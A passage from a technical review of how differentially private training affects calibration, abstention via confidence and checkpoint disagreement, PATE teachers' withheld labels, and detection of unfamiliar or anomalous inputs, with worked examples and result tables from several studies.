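Most of the findings are uncommon. In one of the datasets, ChestX-ray14, only 782 of the 77,870 training images show pneumonia. To stop the network from ignoring such cases, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues multiplied the loss on each positive example by the ratio of negatives to positives, which for pneumonia in that dataset is about 99. This is a common technique, and it helps a model learn from rare cases, but it also changes the probabilities that the loss rewards. If a patient's true risk is p and the weight is w, the weighted loss is lowest when the model predicts

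q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

At a weight of 99, a patient with a 1% risk of pneumonia should get a prediction of 0.5. The third model in the example above comes from the same formula. With a base rate of 15%, the weight is 5.67, which turns risks of 0.55 and 0.05 into predictions of 0.87 and 0.23.

The ordinary network that started from random weights fits this account well. A model that learned nothing about individual patients would minimise the weighted loss by predicting 0.5 for everyone. With the test sets' base rates, that would give an average ECE of about 0.34 and a Brier score of 0.25. The network's actual scores were 0.305 and 0.227, and its AUROC was only somewhat above chance.

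Private training can undo the weighting, because clipping limits exactly those examples that the weights enlarge. The one-parameter model from the previous section shows how. Suppose that all patients look alike and 10% have pneumonia, so the weight is 9. Each sick patient now pushes the prediction up with strength 9(1 − q), and each healthy one pushes it down with strength q. Without clipping, the sides balance at q = 0.5, for an ECE of 0.4. If clipping holds the sick patients' push to C, the balance is

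0.1 × C = 0.9 × q, so q = C/9.

At C = 0.9 the prediction is 0.1, which is perfectly calibrated. At C = 0.1 it is 0.011, so the model greatly underestimates the probability of sickness, but the ECE is only 0.089. Even if the prediction fell to zero, the ECE would be 0.1, a quarter of its value without clipping.

On this account, clipping favours the majority class in both the X-ray study and the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, where it made models overconfident. This pushes a model towards overconfidence if it would otherwise be close to calibrated, but lowers the minority class's predicted probabilities if a weighted loss has inflated them. Results from the private network that started from random weights support this explanation. The network could hardly tell patients apart, so the weighted loss favoured predictions near 0.5, but its ECE and Brier score are only possible if most of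 its predictions were much closer to the base rates.

This remains a conjecture, since nobody has trained these models with an unweighted loss, or with clipping and no noise. The private and ordinary runs also differed in other ways:

- The ordinary models trained for 20 epochs on images that the program randomly flipped and rotated. The private models trained until the budget ran out, on unaltered images.
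- The private models that started from chest X-rays used half the learning rate of the ordinary ones.
- The team kept the version of each model with the best AUROC on validation data, and AUROC ignores the absolute level of the probabilities. For one dataset at the strictest budget, the best private model came after just 184 steps, so it may owe much of its calibration to its starting point.
- There was one run per configuration, so the results don't show how much ECE varies between runs.

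Less overfitting could also contribute. *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026) reports that DP-SGD cut the largest gap between training and test error by more than half, with similar test error. But the paper doesn't measure calibration, and the previous section gave evidence that private models can be badly calibrated without overfitting.

Dividing each ordinary model's predicted odds by w would be a simple test of the weighting explanation. The weighted loss multiplies those odds by w, so the division should bring the model's probabilities back to about the right level. If the ECE then fell below 0.08, the private models would no longer have an advantage. Until somebody runs this test, the study shows only that private training can lower the ECE of a model with inflated probabilities, not that it improves on a reasonably calibrated one.

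The two kinds of study also compute ECE differently. Zhang and colleagues binned the model's confidence in its top answer, while Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues binned the probability of each finding. If a patient's risk is 0.05 and the model predicts 0.23, the second method counts this as an overestimate of 0.18. In the first method, the top answer is "healthy" with confidence 0.77, and it is right 95% of the time, so the model counts as underconfident. A large ECE in the X-ray study therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model was overconfident.

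### Other measurements from 2025 and 2026

Private training still worsens calibration on small image benchmarks. *DP-IVON-Gradsq* (2026) tests a private version of an optimiser that learns a range of plausible values for each parameter, which should help the model estimate its uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, ECE rose sharply as the privacy budget tightened, particularly with small batches.

The result for health records is closer to that of the X-ray study. *Differentially Private and Fairness-Audited Score Diffusion for Irregular Longitudinal Health Records* (2026) compares programs that generate artificial patient records for training other models. The proposed private generator had the lowest ECE, 0.082, and the lowest Brier score, 0.088. But its AUPRC, a ranking measure that emphasizes the patients with the highest scores, was 0.342, compared with 0.549 for the best generator. A non-private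 generator ranked patients well but was poorly calibrated.

Other work infers a change in calibration without measuring it. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) trains a model to predict hospital deaths using federated learning, in which each site trains on its own records and shares only model updates. Adding DP left AUROC almost unchanged (0.898 to 0.896) but lowered AUPRC from 0.255 to 0.215. The paper interprets this as DP disturbing the model's confidence more than its ordering of patients. But AUPRC depends only on the ordering, so a change in confidence alone can't explain the fall. The result is better evidence that DP disturbed the ranking among the highest-risk patients, which AUROC can miss when only about 2% of patients die.

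Private methods that need no training on the real data may avoid much of the loss of calibration. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PrivTab, a network trained on millions of simulated datasets to make predictions from a noisy summary. Given a real dataset, it adds noise at three stages while summarising the records, and it needs no further training. Because its training included the same kind of noise, it can learn to be less confident when the noise is heavy. On 33 real datasets, it beat privately trained logistic regression and a small neural network under moderate to strong privacy. Its advantage was largest in log loss, which reflects both calibration and discrimination, so this is only indirect evidence of better calibration.

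| Study | Setting | Privacy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues | Chest X-rays, best starting point | None, then ε ≤ 1 | ECE better: 0.172 to 0.084 |
| Partohaghighi and colleagues | Handwritten digits, standard DP-SGD | ε from 8 to 0.5 | ECE worse: 0.023 to 0.034 |
| *DP-IVON-Gradsq* | Small images of objects | Decreasing ε | ECE worse |
| *Differentially Private and Fairness-Audited Score Diffusion for Irregular Longitudinal Health Records* | Artificial health records | Private generator against others | Lowest ECE (0.082), weaker ranking |
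| *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* | Deaths in hospital, federated | None, then ε of 1.19 to 9.12, depending on the site | Calibration inferred; AUPRC worse |
| Alrawajfeh and colleagues | 33 tables of records | Six levels, on another scale (μ) | Log loss better than other private methods |

These results can't be tallied for or against DP, because only the first and fifth rows compare the same model with and without it. Federated learning can also damage calibration by itself. In *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, which concerns attacks on connected devices, moving from central to federated training raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.312. When a study adds federation and DP at the same time, we can't attribute the damage to either.

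### What a calibration claim needs

Medical studies of DP often omit information readers need to interpret the results. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat et al., 2025) reviewed 74 of them and found the reporting inconsistent. Studies of calibration should at least include a non-private model trained with the same loss, class weights, resampling and stopping rule, because otherwise the difference in ECE may come from those choices rather than DP. They should also report AUROC and the Brier score of a base-rate forecast alongside ECE, to show whether the model's predictions distinguish between patients.

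The paper also has to state its bins and whether they hold top-answer confidences or the probabilities of one class. Suppose half the patients are sick and get 0.51, and the healthy half get 0.49. With ten equal bins, the groups fall on either side of the boundary at 0.5 and the ECE is 0.49, but with fifteen they share a bin and the ECE is zero. Adding a little random noise to each prediction would also mix the groups and lower the ten-bin ECE, but the sick patients would no longer all rank above the healthy ones. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) uses this effect deliberately. It starts from the smooth calibration error, which doesn't jump at bin boundaries, and proves that adding DP-style noise to the predictions limits the ECE to roughly the square root of that error. So a fall in ECE after adding noise doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become more informative.

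A single number also doesn't show the direction of the error. Medical statisticians often fit a line from the model's logits to those of the actual risks. The ideal slope is 1 and the ideal intercept is 0. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. *FedMann*, a study of the blood cancer multiple myeloma, compared two models without DP that had the same Brier score of 0.171 on the same test set. The federated model had a slope of 0.76 and an intercept near zero, so its predictions were somewhat too extreme. The local model had a slope of 2.30 and an intercept of 1.82, so its predictions were not extreme enough and too low. Clipping that favours the majority and a loss that inflates the minority would also affect the slope and intercept differently.

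Finally, the reported ε has to be the one that training achieved, and the unit it protects has to be stated. In *HIV-PrivFed*, a study of HIV risk, Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues (2026) computed the achieved ε separately for each of 13 European cities. The worst city's ε ranged from 22.1 to 224.1 across their settings, far above the nominal targets and too high to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. When they enforced ε = 4, AUROC fell to 0.524, which is close to chance, so even a perfect ECE would reflect little more than how common HIV was in the sample.

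## Can a private model tell which answers to withhold?

Private models can pick out some of their wrong answers, but usually less well than ordinary models can. On a hard task, a private model may have to withhold most of its answers before the rest are as accurate as those of an ordinary model that answers everything. Overconfidence alone doesn't explain this, because abstention depends on how the confidence scores rank the answers, not on how high the scores are.

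The main evidence comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-18, a small image network by current standards, on four datasets: FashionMNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (objects and animals), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They compared six ways of abstaining, both without differential privacy and with it at ε = 7, 3 and 1, using five random seeds throughout. They do not mention pre-training on public data, which usually makes private models much more accurate.

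### What each method costs in privacy

An abstention method uses extra privacy budget if it needs several training runs on the same private data. Four of the six methods need only one run.

| Method | Where the doubt score comes from | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | The probability of the top answer | 1 |
| Self-adaptive training | The same, after training with an extra "abstain" class for hard examples | 1 |
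| Monte Carlo dropout | Average confidence over random versions of the network with some parts switched off | 1 |
| Checkpoint disagreement | Changes of answer among copies of the model saved during training | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | Average confidence of five separately trained models | 5 |
| SelectiveNet | Confidence of a network trained for one particular answer rate | 5 (one per answer rate) |

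Self-adaptive training changes the loss function, but the privacy guarantee still holds because DP-SGD clips the gradients and adds noise whatever the loss is. The other three single-run methods only process the output of private training, so they cause no additional privacy loss under the post-processing rule.

Each five-run method has to split one privacy budget across its runs. Under the square-root rule for composition, each run gets about ε/√5, so a total of 7 leaves 3.1 per run, a total of 3 leaves 1.3, and a total of 1 leaves 0.45. Each member of the ensemble therefore trains with much more noise than a single model would. SelectiveNet uses five runs to cover five different answer rates, so a developer who needed only one rate could use the whole budget for a single run.

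Another option is to split the data into five parts and train one model on each. Each record is in only one part, so every model can use the full ε, but it trains on only a fifth of the examples. Rabanser and colleagues also tried this. At every privacy level, the split ensembles were less accurate than the ordinary ones and worse at abstaining.

A doubt score taken from a non-private model needs the same protection as the answers, because even one number per input can reveal who was in the data. Alrawajfeh and colleagues attacked two non-private models for tabular data, TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2, which tend to be more confident about records they were given than about new ones. Using only the models' predictions on a dataset of maternal health records, they could tell almost perfectly whether the most exposed record was in the data.

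### Disagreement among checkpoints

The method that did best under privacy uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. It works like this:

1. Save a checkpoint at regular intervals. Rabanser and colleagues saved one every 50 batches.
2. Run the new input through the final model and note its answer, L.
3. Run the input through each checkpoint. Record a 1 if the answer differs from L and a 0 if it is the same.
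4. Multiply the record for checkpoint t out of T by (t/T)^k, so that late disagreements count more. The study used k = 3.
5. Add up the results. If the total is at or below a threshold, output L, and otherwise withhold it.

Suppose there are five checkpoints, and the last is the final model. With k = 3, their weights are 0.008, 0.064, 0.216, 0.512 and 1. For one X-ray, the first checkpoint answers "healthy" and the rest answer "pneumonia", so the total is 0.008. For another, only the fourth answers "healthy", so the total is 0.512. Both X-rays have one disagreement and the same final answer, but a threshold of 0.1 releases the first diagnosis and withholds the second.

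The checkpoints cost no extra privacy because the budget already covers them. A privacy accountant calculates the total loss as if an attacker could see the model after every step. The total therefore holds for the whole sequence of models, and comparing their answers is post-processing. (The threshold is a separate matter. Choosing it on private data has its own privacy cost.)

Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which includes the 2023 study, explains why late disagreement should indicate a likely error. Training keeps moving the model among solutions that fit the data about equally well. If these solutions give different answers for an input, the data doesn't determine the answer. The input may be ambiguous, so different batches pull the model in different directions, or the data may contain too few similar examples.

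Without privacy, the method roughly matches an ensemble while using a fraction of the training compute. The thesis compares accuracies on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10, when the system answers 80% of inputs. Plain confidence gives 82.1%, checkpoint disagreement 84.6%, and an ensemble of ten models 84.7%. Ten checkpoints are enough if the system withholds no more than 30–50% of its answers, and 25 to 50 checkpoints help when it withholds more. The main drawback is the extra computation when the system is used, since every input has to go through all the checkpoints.

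The study doesn't test why the method still works so well under differential privacy. The noise in DP-SGD may help, because it shifts the model slightly at every step, and answers near a decision boundary are the most likely to flip. The method also uses only each checkpoint's answer, so inflated confidence doesn't affect it directly.

Rabanser warns that the signal fades if training converges to almost identical solutions, because the checkpoints then rarely disagree. This might happen when a short fine-tuning run barely changes a large pre-trained network.

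### A confident mistake about an outlier

Under differential privacy, a model's plain confidence can become a poor guide to which answers to withhold, even if accuracy stays the same. To show this, Rabanser and colleagues generated 1,000 red points in a cloud around the origin and a single blue point about ten units to the right. They trained logistic regressions on these points without privacy and at ε = 7, 3 and 1, then tested them on new points generated the same way.

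The non-private model put its boundary between the cloud and the outlier and classified both correctly, but only because of one record, the blue point. Without it, every training example is red, and nothing in the data would lead a model to predict blue anywhere. A sufficiently private model's prediction at the blue point's location must be much the same as if the point had never been in the data.

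All three private models misclassified the outlier as red and made no other mistakes, so their accuracy was the same. But their confidence in that wrong answer rose as ε fell, so a system that withholds its least confident answers would be less likely to withhold this one as the privacy guarantee got stronger.

The example has one outlier and was built to show the problem, so we can't use it to estimate how common such mistakes are. Rabanser and colleagues also looked for the effect in real images by removing 50% to 99% of one class from the CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST training data. Within that class, the non-private models still released right answers before wrong ones. When the class was very rare, the private models often did the reverse, which is worse than choosing at random.

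### A score that allows for lower accuracy

A model that is more accurate overall will usually be more accurate on any subset of answers it releases, even if it is no better at choosing which ones to release. Researchers often control for this by stopping the better model's training early, so that both models have the same accuracy. This doesn't work well for comparing privacy levels, because each step of DP-SGD increases ε. A model meant to reach ε = 7 would stop at a lower ε, perhaps close to that of the model it is being compared with.

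Rabanser and colleagues instead compare each model with the best abstention possible at its own accuracy. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. A perfect doubt score would release those 80 answers first, so the accuracy on released answers would be 100% up to an answer rate of 0.8. To answer 90 questions, the model would have to include ten wrong answers, and its accuracy would be 80/90, or 0.889. In general, for a model with overall accuracy a, the best possible accuracy at answer rate c is

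1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

The score is the area between this ideal curve and the model's curve, over answer rates from 0 to 1. A perfect ranking scores 0, and higher is worse. A random ranking has accuracy a at every answer rate, which gives a score of −a ln a, or about 0.18 for a = 0.8.

These are the scores for plain confidence and checkpoint disagreement:

| Dataset | Method | No privacy | ε = 7 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
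|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Confidence | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.041 |
| | Checkpoints | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence | 0.019 | 0.105 | 0.133 | 0.205 |
| | Checkpoints | 0.009 | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.152 |
| SVHN | Confidence | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.040 |
| | Checkpoints | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.027 |
| GTSRB | Confidence | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.109 |
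| | Checkpoints | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.062 |

Checkpoint disagreement beat plain confidence in every private setting. Scores mostly got worse as ε fell, but on GTSRB the checkpoint method did worse without privacy than at ε = 7 or 3. SelectiveNet also did slightly better at ε = 3 than at ε = 7 on all four datasets, although it was usually the worst method at both.

The ensemble's results depended on the privacy budget. At ε = 7 it had the best score of any method on GTSRB (0.003) and nearly the best on CIFAR-10 (0.099). At ε = 1 it had the worst score on both, at 0.127 and 0.222. Averaging five models helps when each has a reasonable budget, but not when each has to train at ε = 0.45. Splitting the data worsened the CIFAR-10 score at ε = 7 from 0.099 to 0.149.

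From these scores, Rabanser and colleagues conclude that DP harms abstention beyond the loss of accuracy. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because they still depend on accuracy. To see how much, take a simple doubt score that labels each answer "sure" or "unsure". Suppose that it labels 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong answers "sure", however many of each there are. Its AUROC is then always 0.8, so its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones never changes. But its distance from the ideal curve does:

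| Overall accuracy | AUROC | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0.8 | 0.023 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.063 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.139 |

A fall in accuracy from 93% to 80% nearly triples the score by itself. On FashionMNIST, the score for plain confidence only doubled between no privacy and ε = 1, so lower accuracy might explain the whole increase.

It is less likely to explain the CIFAR-10 result. In the thesis, the same kind of network reaches 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without privacy, and the score of 0.019 is a little better than the example's 0.023 at about that accuracy. At ε = 1, plain confidence scored 0.205, while the example never exceeds about 0.165 at any accuracy. So the ranking itself probably got worse. Other doubt scores with the same AUROC can have somewhat different areas, so this is a rough check. Reporting the AUROC of right against wrong answers would test this more directly.

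Later work by two members of the team also suggests caution. The thesis points out that the 2023 score is the same as an older measure, the excess area under the risk–coverage curve, and that ideal curves of this kind become loose when accuracy is low. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, break the distance from the ideal curve into five sources:

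- labels that no model could predict from the input
- a model too limited for the task
- a poor ranking of right and wrong answers
- chance variation in a finite test set
- practical problems, such as test data that differs from the training data.

They add that the sources can interact. For example, a more capable model often makes fewer mistakes and also ranks its answers better, so it is hard to say how much of an improvement comes from each. DP can presumably make a model both less accurate and worse at ranking. They also prove that recalibration cannot improve abstention if it keeps the scores in the same order, so temperature scaling, for example, may fix a private model's confidence without helping it choose which answers to withhold.

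### How many answers are left

For someone deploying a private model, a more practical question is how many answers it can give while matching the ordinary model's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues measured the accuracy of a non-private model that answered everything, then found the highest answer rate at which the private model was as accurate:

| Dataset | Method | ε = 7 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
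| FashionMNIST | Confidence | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| | Checkpoints | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| SVHN | Confidence | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| | Checkpoints | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| GTSRB | Confidence | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| | Checkpoints | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| | Checkpoints | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

On the first three datasets, a private model at ε = 7 can match the ordinary model's accuracy by withholding between 7% and 26% of its answers, depending on the method. On CIFAR-10, it has to withhold over 70% even at ε = 7. At ε = 1, it cannot match that accuracy at any useful answer rate using plain confidence. Using checkpoint disagreement, it can do so when answering 4% of images, but the standard deviation is 4 percentage points, so this is hard to distinguish from zero. Checkpoint disagreement usually lets the model keep the most answers, but plain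 confidence did slightly better on CIFAR-10 at ε = 7.

Part of this loss is unavoidable, however good the doubt score is. The formula for the ideal curve shows how much. If the private model's accuracy is a and the ordinary model's is b, the best possible accuracy a/c falls to b when

c = a/b.

A private model with 60% accuracy could therefore match an ordinary model's 93% accuracy on at most 65% of inputs. It would have to leave the other 35% unanswered because it makes too many mistakes, and only unanswered inputs beyond that 35% result from its failure to identify those mistakes.

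Matching the ordinary model's accuracy by answering fewer inputs also doesn't make the private model as good, because it answers only easy inputs while the ordinary model answers the hard ones too. In the thesis, an ordinary ResNet-18 using plain confidence is 98.5% accurate on the 30% of CIFAR-10 images where its confidence is highest. A private model that must answer only 29% of images to match the ordinary model's overall accuracy is much less accurate than the ordinary model at a similar answer rate.

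Pre-training should help a lot, because it narrows the accuracy gap between private and ordinary models. At the accuracies Zhang and colleagues measured with ε = 8, perfect abstention would let the private model match the ordinary one at an answer rate of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, 0.93 on QNLI and 0.92 on Food101. These rates are upper limits, and how close a real doubt score gets to them depends on how well it ranks the answers, which neither accuracy nor ECE measures.

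Newer results on pre-trained models are encouraging but indirect. The thesis repeats the 2023 private experiments without adding pre-trained models. Alrawajfeh and colleagues report that PrivTab, the pre-trained network for tabular data, remains well calibrated under strong privacy. Its confidence reflects the privacy noise, so it should help identify which answers to withhold. But the AUROC they report measures how well PrivTab separates the classes, such as patients with and without a disease. Abstention requires separating right answers from wrong ones, which a model can do badly even when it separates the classes well.

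### Teachers that stay silent

Abstention can also save privacy budget, as it does in PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), an alternative to DP-SGD. PATE splits the private data into many parts and trains a separate "teacher" model on each, without noise. The teachers vote on labels for public, unlabelled examples. PATE adds noise to the vote counts and releases the winning label. A "student" model learns from these labelled examples, and the developer publishes only the student.

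One person's record is in one part of the data, so it can influence only one teacher's vote. That vote matters more when the result is close. The original PATE paper, *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016), points out that in a near-tie, the released label can depend on a single teacher.

For example, suppose 250 teachers choose between two labels, and the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 40. The probability that noise makes the wrong label win is

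½ erfc(gap / (2 × 40)),

where the gap is the difference between the two vote counts, and erfc is a standard function that falls very quickly as its argument grows.

| Votes | Probability that the other label wins | Change if one teacher switches sides |
|---|---|---|
| 240 to 10 | about 1 in 40,000 | 0.0004 percentage points |
| 130 to 120 | 43% | 1.4 percentage points |

When the teachers agree, removing any one person's record would almost certainly not change the label, so releasing it reveals very little. When they are split, releasing the label reveals more, and the label is also more likely to be wrong.

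Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) used this in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* to withhold some of the teachers' labels. Before releasing a label, their method adds noise to the highest vote count and checks whether the result reaches a threshold. If it does, the method adds fresh, smaller noise to the vote counts and releases the winning label. Otherwise, the student gets no label for that example.

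The check needs noise of its own, because whether the teachers agree is also private information. One experiment on printed characters used 5,000 teachers, a threshold of 3,500 and noise with a standard deviation of 1,500. A unanimous vote then passes the check 84% of the time, and a label with only 2,500 votes passes 25% of the time. Raising the threshold to 5,000 cuts these figures to 50% and 5%. A stricter check therefore removes most of the doubtful labels but also loses many good ones. Checking every example also uses up some of the privacy budget, between a third and a half of it in another experiment.

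Even so, the new version gave better students for the same or less privacy budget:

| Task | Version of PATE | Labels released | ε | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Original | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| | Original | 1,000 | 8.03 | 98.1% | |
| | With silence | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | |
| SVHN | Original | 500 | 5.04 | 82.7% | 92.8% |
| | Original | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | |
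| | With silence | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | |

On SVHN, the teachers released three times as many labels as in the larger original run, at a much smaller ε. Withholding answers doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the new version also replaced Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which is less likely to produce extreme values that change the winning label. (*Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) tested a family of distributions that includes both and found Gaussian noise close to the best for private voting.) But Papernot and colleagues found that in some experiments, students trained on the private labels almost always did better than students trained on the same number of non-private ones. Noise can't improve a label, so these students probably did better because the teachers had withheld the labels they would have got wrong.

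The ε values depend on how strongly the teachers agreed, and therefore on the private data, so publishing them exactly would leak a little information. Papernot and colleagues show how to publish a noisy version instead, which increases ε by less than 50%.

PATE's results are compatible with the finding that splitting the data makes ensembles worse at abstaining, because the two methods add noise in different places. In the split ensembles that Rabanser and colleagues tested, each of the five models had to train with DP-SGD on a fifth of the data. PATE's teachers train without noise, and there are hundreds or thousands of them, so their agreement is a clearer signal. However, PATE needs public examples similar to the private ones and enough private data to train every teacher reasonably well.

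PATE also abstains at a different stage, with the teachers withholding labels while the student is training. The finished student answers every question, and the accuracies in the table cover all the test inputs. They show that the teachers could identify which labels to withhold, but they don't measure whether the student can do the same with its own answers.

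## Do private models recognise unfamiliar inputs?

Private training can help detect odd records in a model's own training data, but in one recent study it badly weakened the detection of abnormal new inputs. Almost nobody seems to have tested the most common case, a classifier given an input unlike anything it trained on. Discussions also tend to mix up three questions that arise when, for example, an X-ray model is moved to a new hospital: whether its answers are still right (accuracy under shift), whether its confidence matches its new accuracy (calibration under shift), and whether it gives the new X-rays higher uncertainty scores than the old ones (detection).

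Suppose a model is right 90% of the time at both hospitals and always 90% confident. It is equally accurate and perfectly calibrated at both, but its AUROC for detecting the new X-rays is 0.5 because its confidence is the same on every X-ray. If its accuracy on the new X-rays instead falls to 60%, and its confidence falls to 60% on each of them, the model is less accurate but still perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC for detection is 1.

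### Calibration on new datasets

Zhang and colleagues took the language models they had fine-tuned on one dataset and tested them on others, without further training. These are some of the results, with the private models at ε = 8:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, private | ECE, ordinary | ECE, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Scitail | 78.5% | 77.6% | 0.135 | 0.217 |
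| MNLI | RTE | 79.1% | 74.4% | 0.152 | 0.254 |
| MNLI | HANS | 66.8% | 52.0% | 0.269 | 0.479 |
| MNLI | WNLI | 50.7% | 45.1% | 0.468 | 0.549 |
| QNLI | Scitail | 74.5% | 72.9% | 0.069 | 0.267 |
| QNLI | HANS | 53.8% | 50.5% | 0.197 | 0.493 |
| QQP | MRPC | 72.6% | 74.8% | 0.264 | 0.252 |

The private model was worse calibrated in every row except the last, where it was also slightly more accurate. Zhang and colleagues add that the gap is much smaller than on familiar data, because all the models are inaccurate and badly calibrated on the new datasets.

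On MNLI's own test data, the private model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.4 times the ordinary model's, compared with 1.6 times on Scitail and 1.2 times on WNLI. The ratio shrinks because an overconfident model's ECE can't exceed its error rate. The private model is already close to that limit, and the ordinary model approaches it when it makes many mistakes and stays confident. For example, when the MNLI models had to answer QNLI questions, both were right about half the time, and their ECEs were 0.443 and 0.494.

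The difference in ECE shrinks less reliably. For the MNLI models, it was 0.096 on familiar data, 0.082 on Scitail and 0.210 on HANS. For the QNLI models, it grew from 0.121 on familiar data to 0.198 on Scitail.

Models trained without DP also have trouble with unfamiliar inputs, and recalibrating them on familiar data may not help. In *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) studied such models for predicting the properties of materials. They found that adjusting the uncertainty estimates on familiar materials could make those estimates worse on unfamiliar ones.

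### Accuracy at new hospitals

The table also shows that DP's effect on accuracy under shift varies by dataset. The private MNLI model was less than one point behind the ordinary one on Scitail but 15 points behind on HANS, where it did little better than guessing.

The best medical evidence comes from the X-ray study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues. They left out each of their five datasets in turn, trained on the other four, and tested on the one they had left out. For networks that started from chest X-rays, the average AUROC was:

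| | Dataset in training | Dataset left out | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.871 | 0.803 | 0.068 |
| Private, ε ≤ 1 | 0.821 | 0.765 | 0.056 |

The private models lost slightly less from the move, but this is weak evidence that privacy makes a model more robust, because a model that performs worse to begin with can drop less before it reaches chance. The private network that started from random weights lost only 0.011, since it was close to chance everywhere.

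The comparison also mixes the effects of a new hospital and more training data. The smallest dataset has 12,000 training images, while the other four have about 411,000 together. The private network pretrained on labelled photographs scored higher on the smallest dataset after training on the other four (0.610) than after training on that dataset itself (0.594).

The average obscures a large drop on one dataset, from a German intensive care unit. When that dataset was left out, the private network that started from chest X-rays fell from 0.835 to 0.662 on it, slightly below the network that started from photographs. The X-rays it started from came from emergency patients, which may be why they helped so little. The ordinary network also fell sharply, from 0.888 to 0.726.

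An earlier clinical test was inconclusive. In *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020), Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues used the records of 21,877 intensive care stays to predict deaths, long stays and the need for drugs that raise blood pressure. They trained models on one year's records and tested them on later ones. The hospital changed its records software between 2008 and 2009, so the data contained one large shift among several small ones. In theory, private models might perform better under such shifts, because they depend less on particular records.

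They found no significant correlation between privacy and robustness. Private models were steadier than ordinary ones at predicting deaths across the software change, but not on the other tasks. The trouble is that privacy had already ruined many of the models. For predicting deaths, the AUROC of logistic regression fell from 0.82 to 0.60 at ε = 3.5, and a neural network's fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Suriyakumar and colleagues say that this loss was too extreme to settle the question. (Their "low privacy" setting doesn't help, since its ε was over 100,000.)

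Private training has improved since 2020, when a private X-ray classifier did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49 at ε = 0.84. The best private network of 2026 reached 0.737 at ε ≤ 1 on the same collection of X-rays, though it had fewer labels to predict.

The training method also affects how accurate a private model is on unfamiliar inputs. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models*, trained networks on images of digits and clothes rotated by 15 to 75 degrees, and tested them at 0 and 90 degrees. One method encouraged the network to treat rotated copies of an image alike. At the same ε, networks trained this way were consistently more accurate at the new angles than networks trained the standard way.

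### The case that privacy helps detection

*Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection via Differential Privacy* (Du, Jia and Song, 2019) argues that DP should make outliers easier to find. A private model can't depend much on any one record, so it learns the common pattern and fits rare records badly. The loss on rare records stays high, so a loss threshold can pick them out.

They support this with a theorem. In simplified form, it states that

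loss on an outlier − loss on normal data ≥ T − 2(ξ + A).

Here T is how much harder the outlier is for an ideal model, ξ is how far private training falls short of that model, and A is how much outliers in the training data can distort the trained model. More noise raises ξ and lowers A, so an intermediate amount should work best.

The theorem helps with this intuition but guarantees almost nothing at ordinary privacy budgets. In the theorem, A includes the term e^(cε) − 1, where c is the number of outliers in the training data. With 60 outliers and ε = 1, that term is about 10²⁶, even though the theorem assumes losses between 0 and 1. With 60 outliers, the bound is positive only if ε is below 0.007.

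The experiments are more persuasive. Du and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to reconstruct it, on 60,000 images. Most were handwritten digits, and between 0.1% and 10% were letters. The anomaly score was the reconstruction error. They tested whether it could find the letters in the training data, and also new letters among new digits. The results are AUPRCs, so higher is better:

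| Letters in training data | Test | Ordinary | Clipping only | Noise σ = 5 | σ = 10 | σ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Letters in the training data | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.902 | 0.659 |
| 0.1% | New letters | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.921 |
| 10% | Letters in the training data | 0.722 | 0.778 | 0.953 | 0.971 | 0.885 |
| 10% | New letters | 0.681 | 0.747 | 0.954 | 0.975 | 0.903 |

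With 10% letters, private training improved the detector from mediocre to very good. Most of the gain came from the noise, since clipping alone helped only a little. The privacy protection was also meaningful, because σ = 10 gives an ε well below 1 here by a standard approximation.

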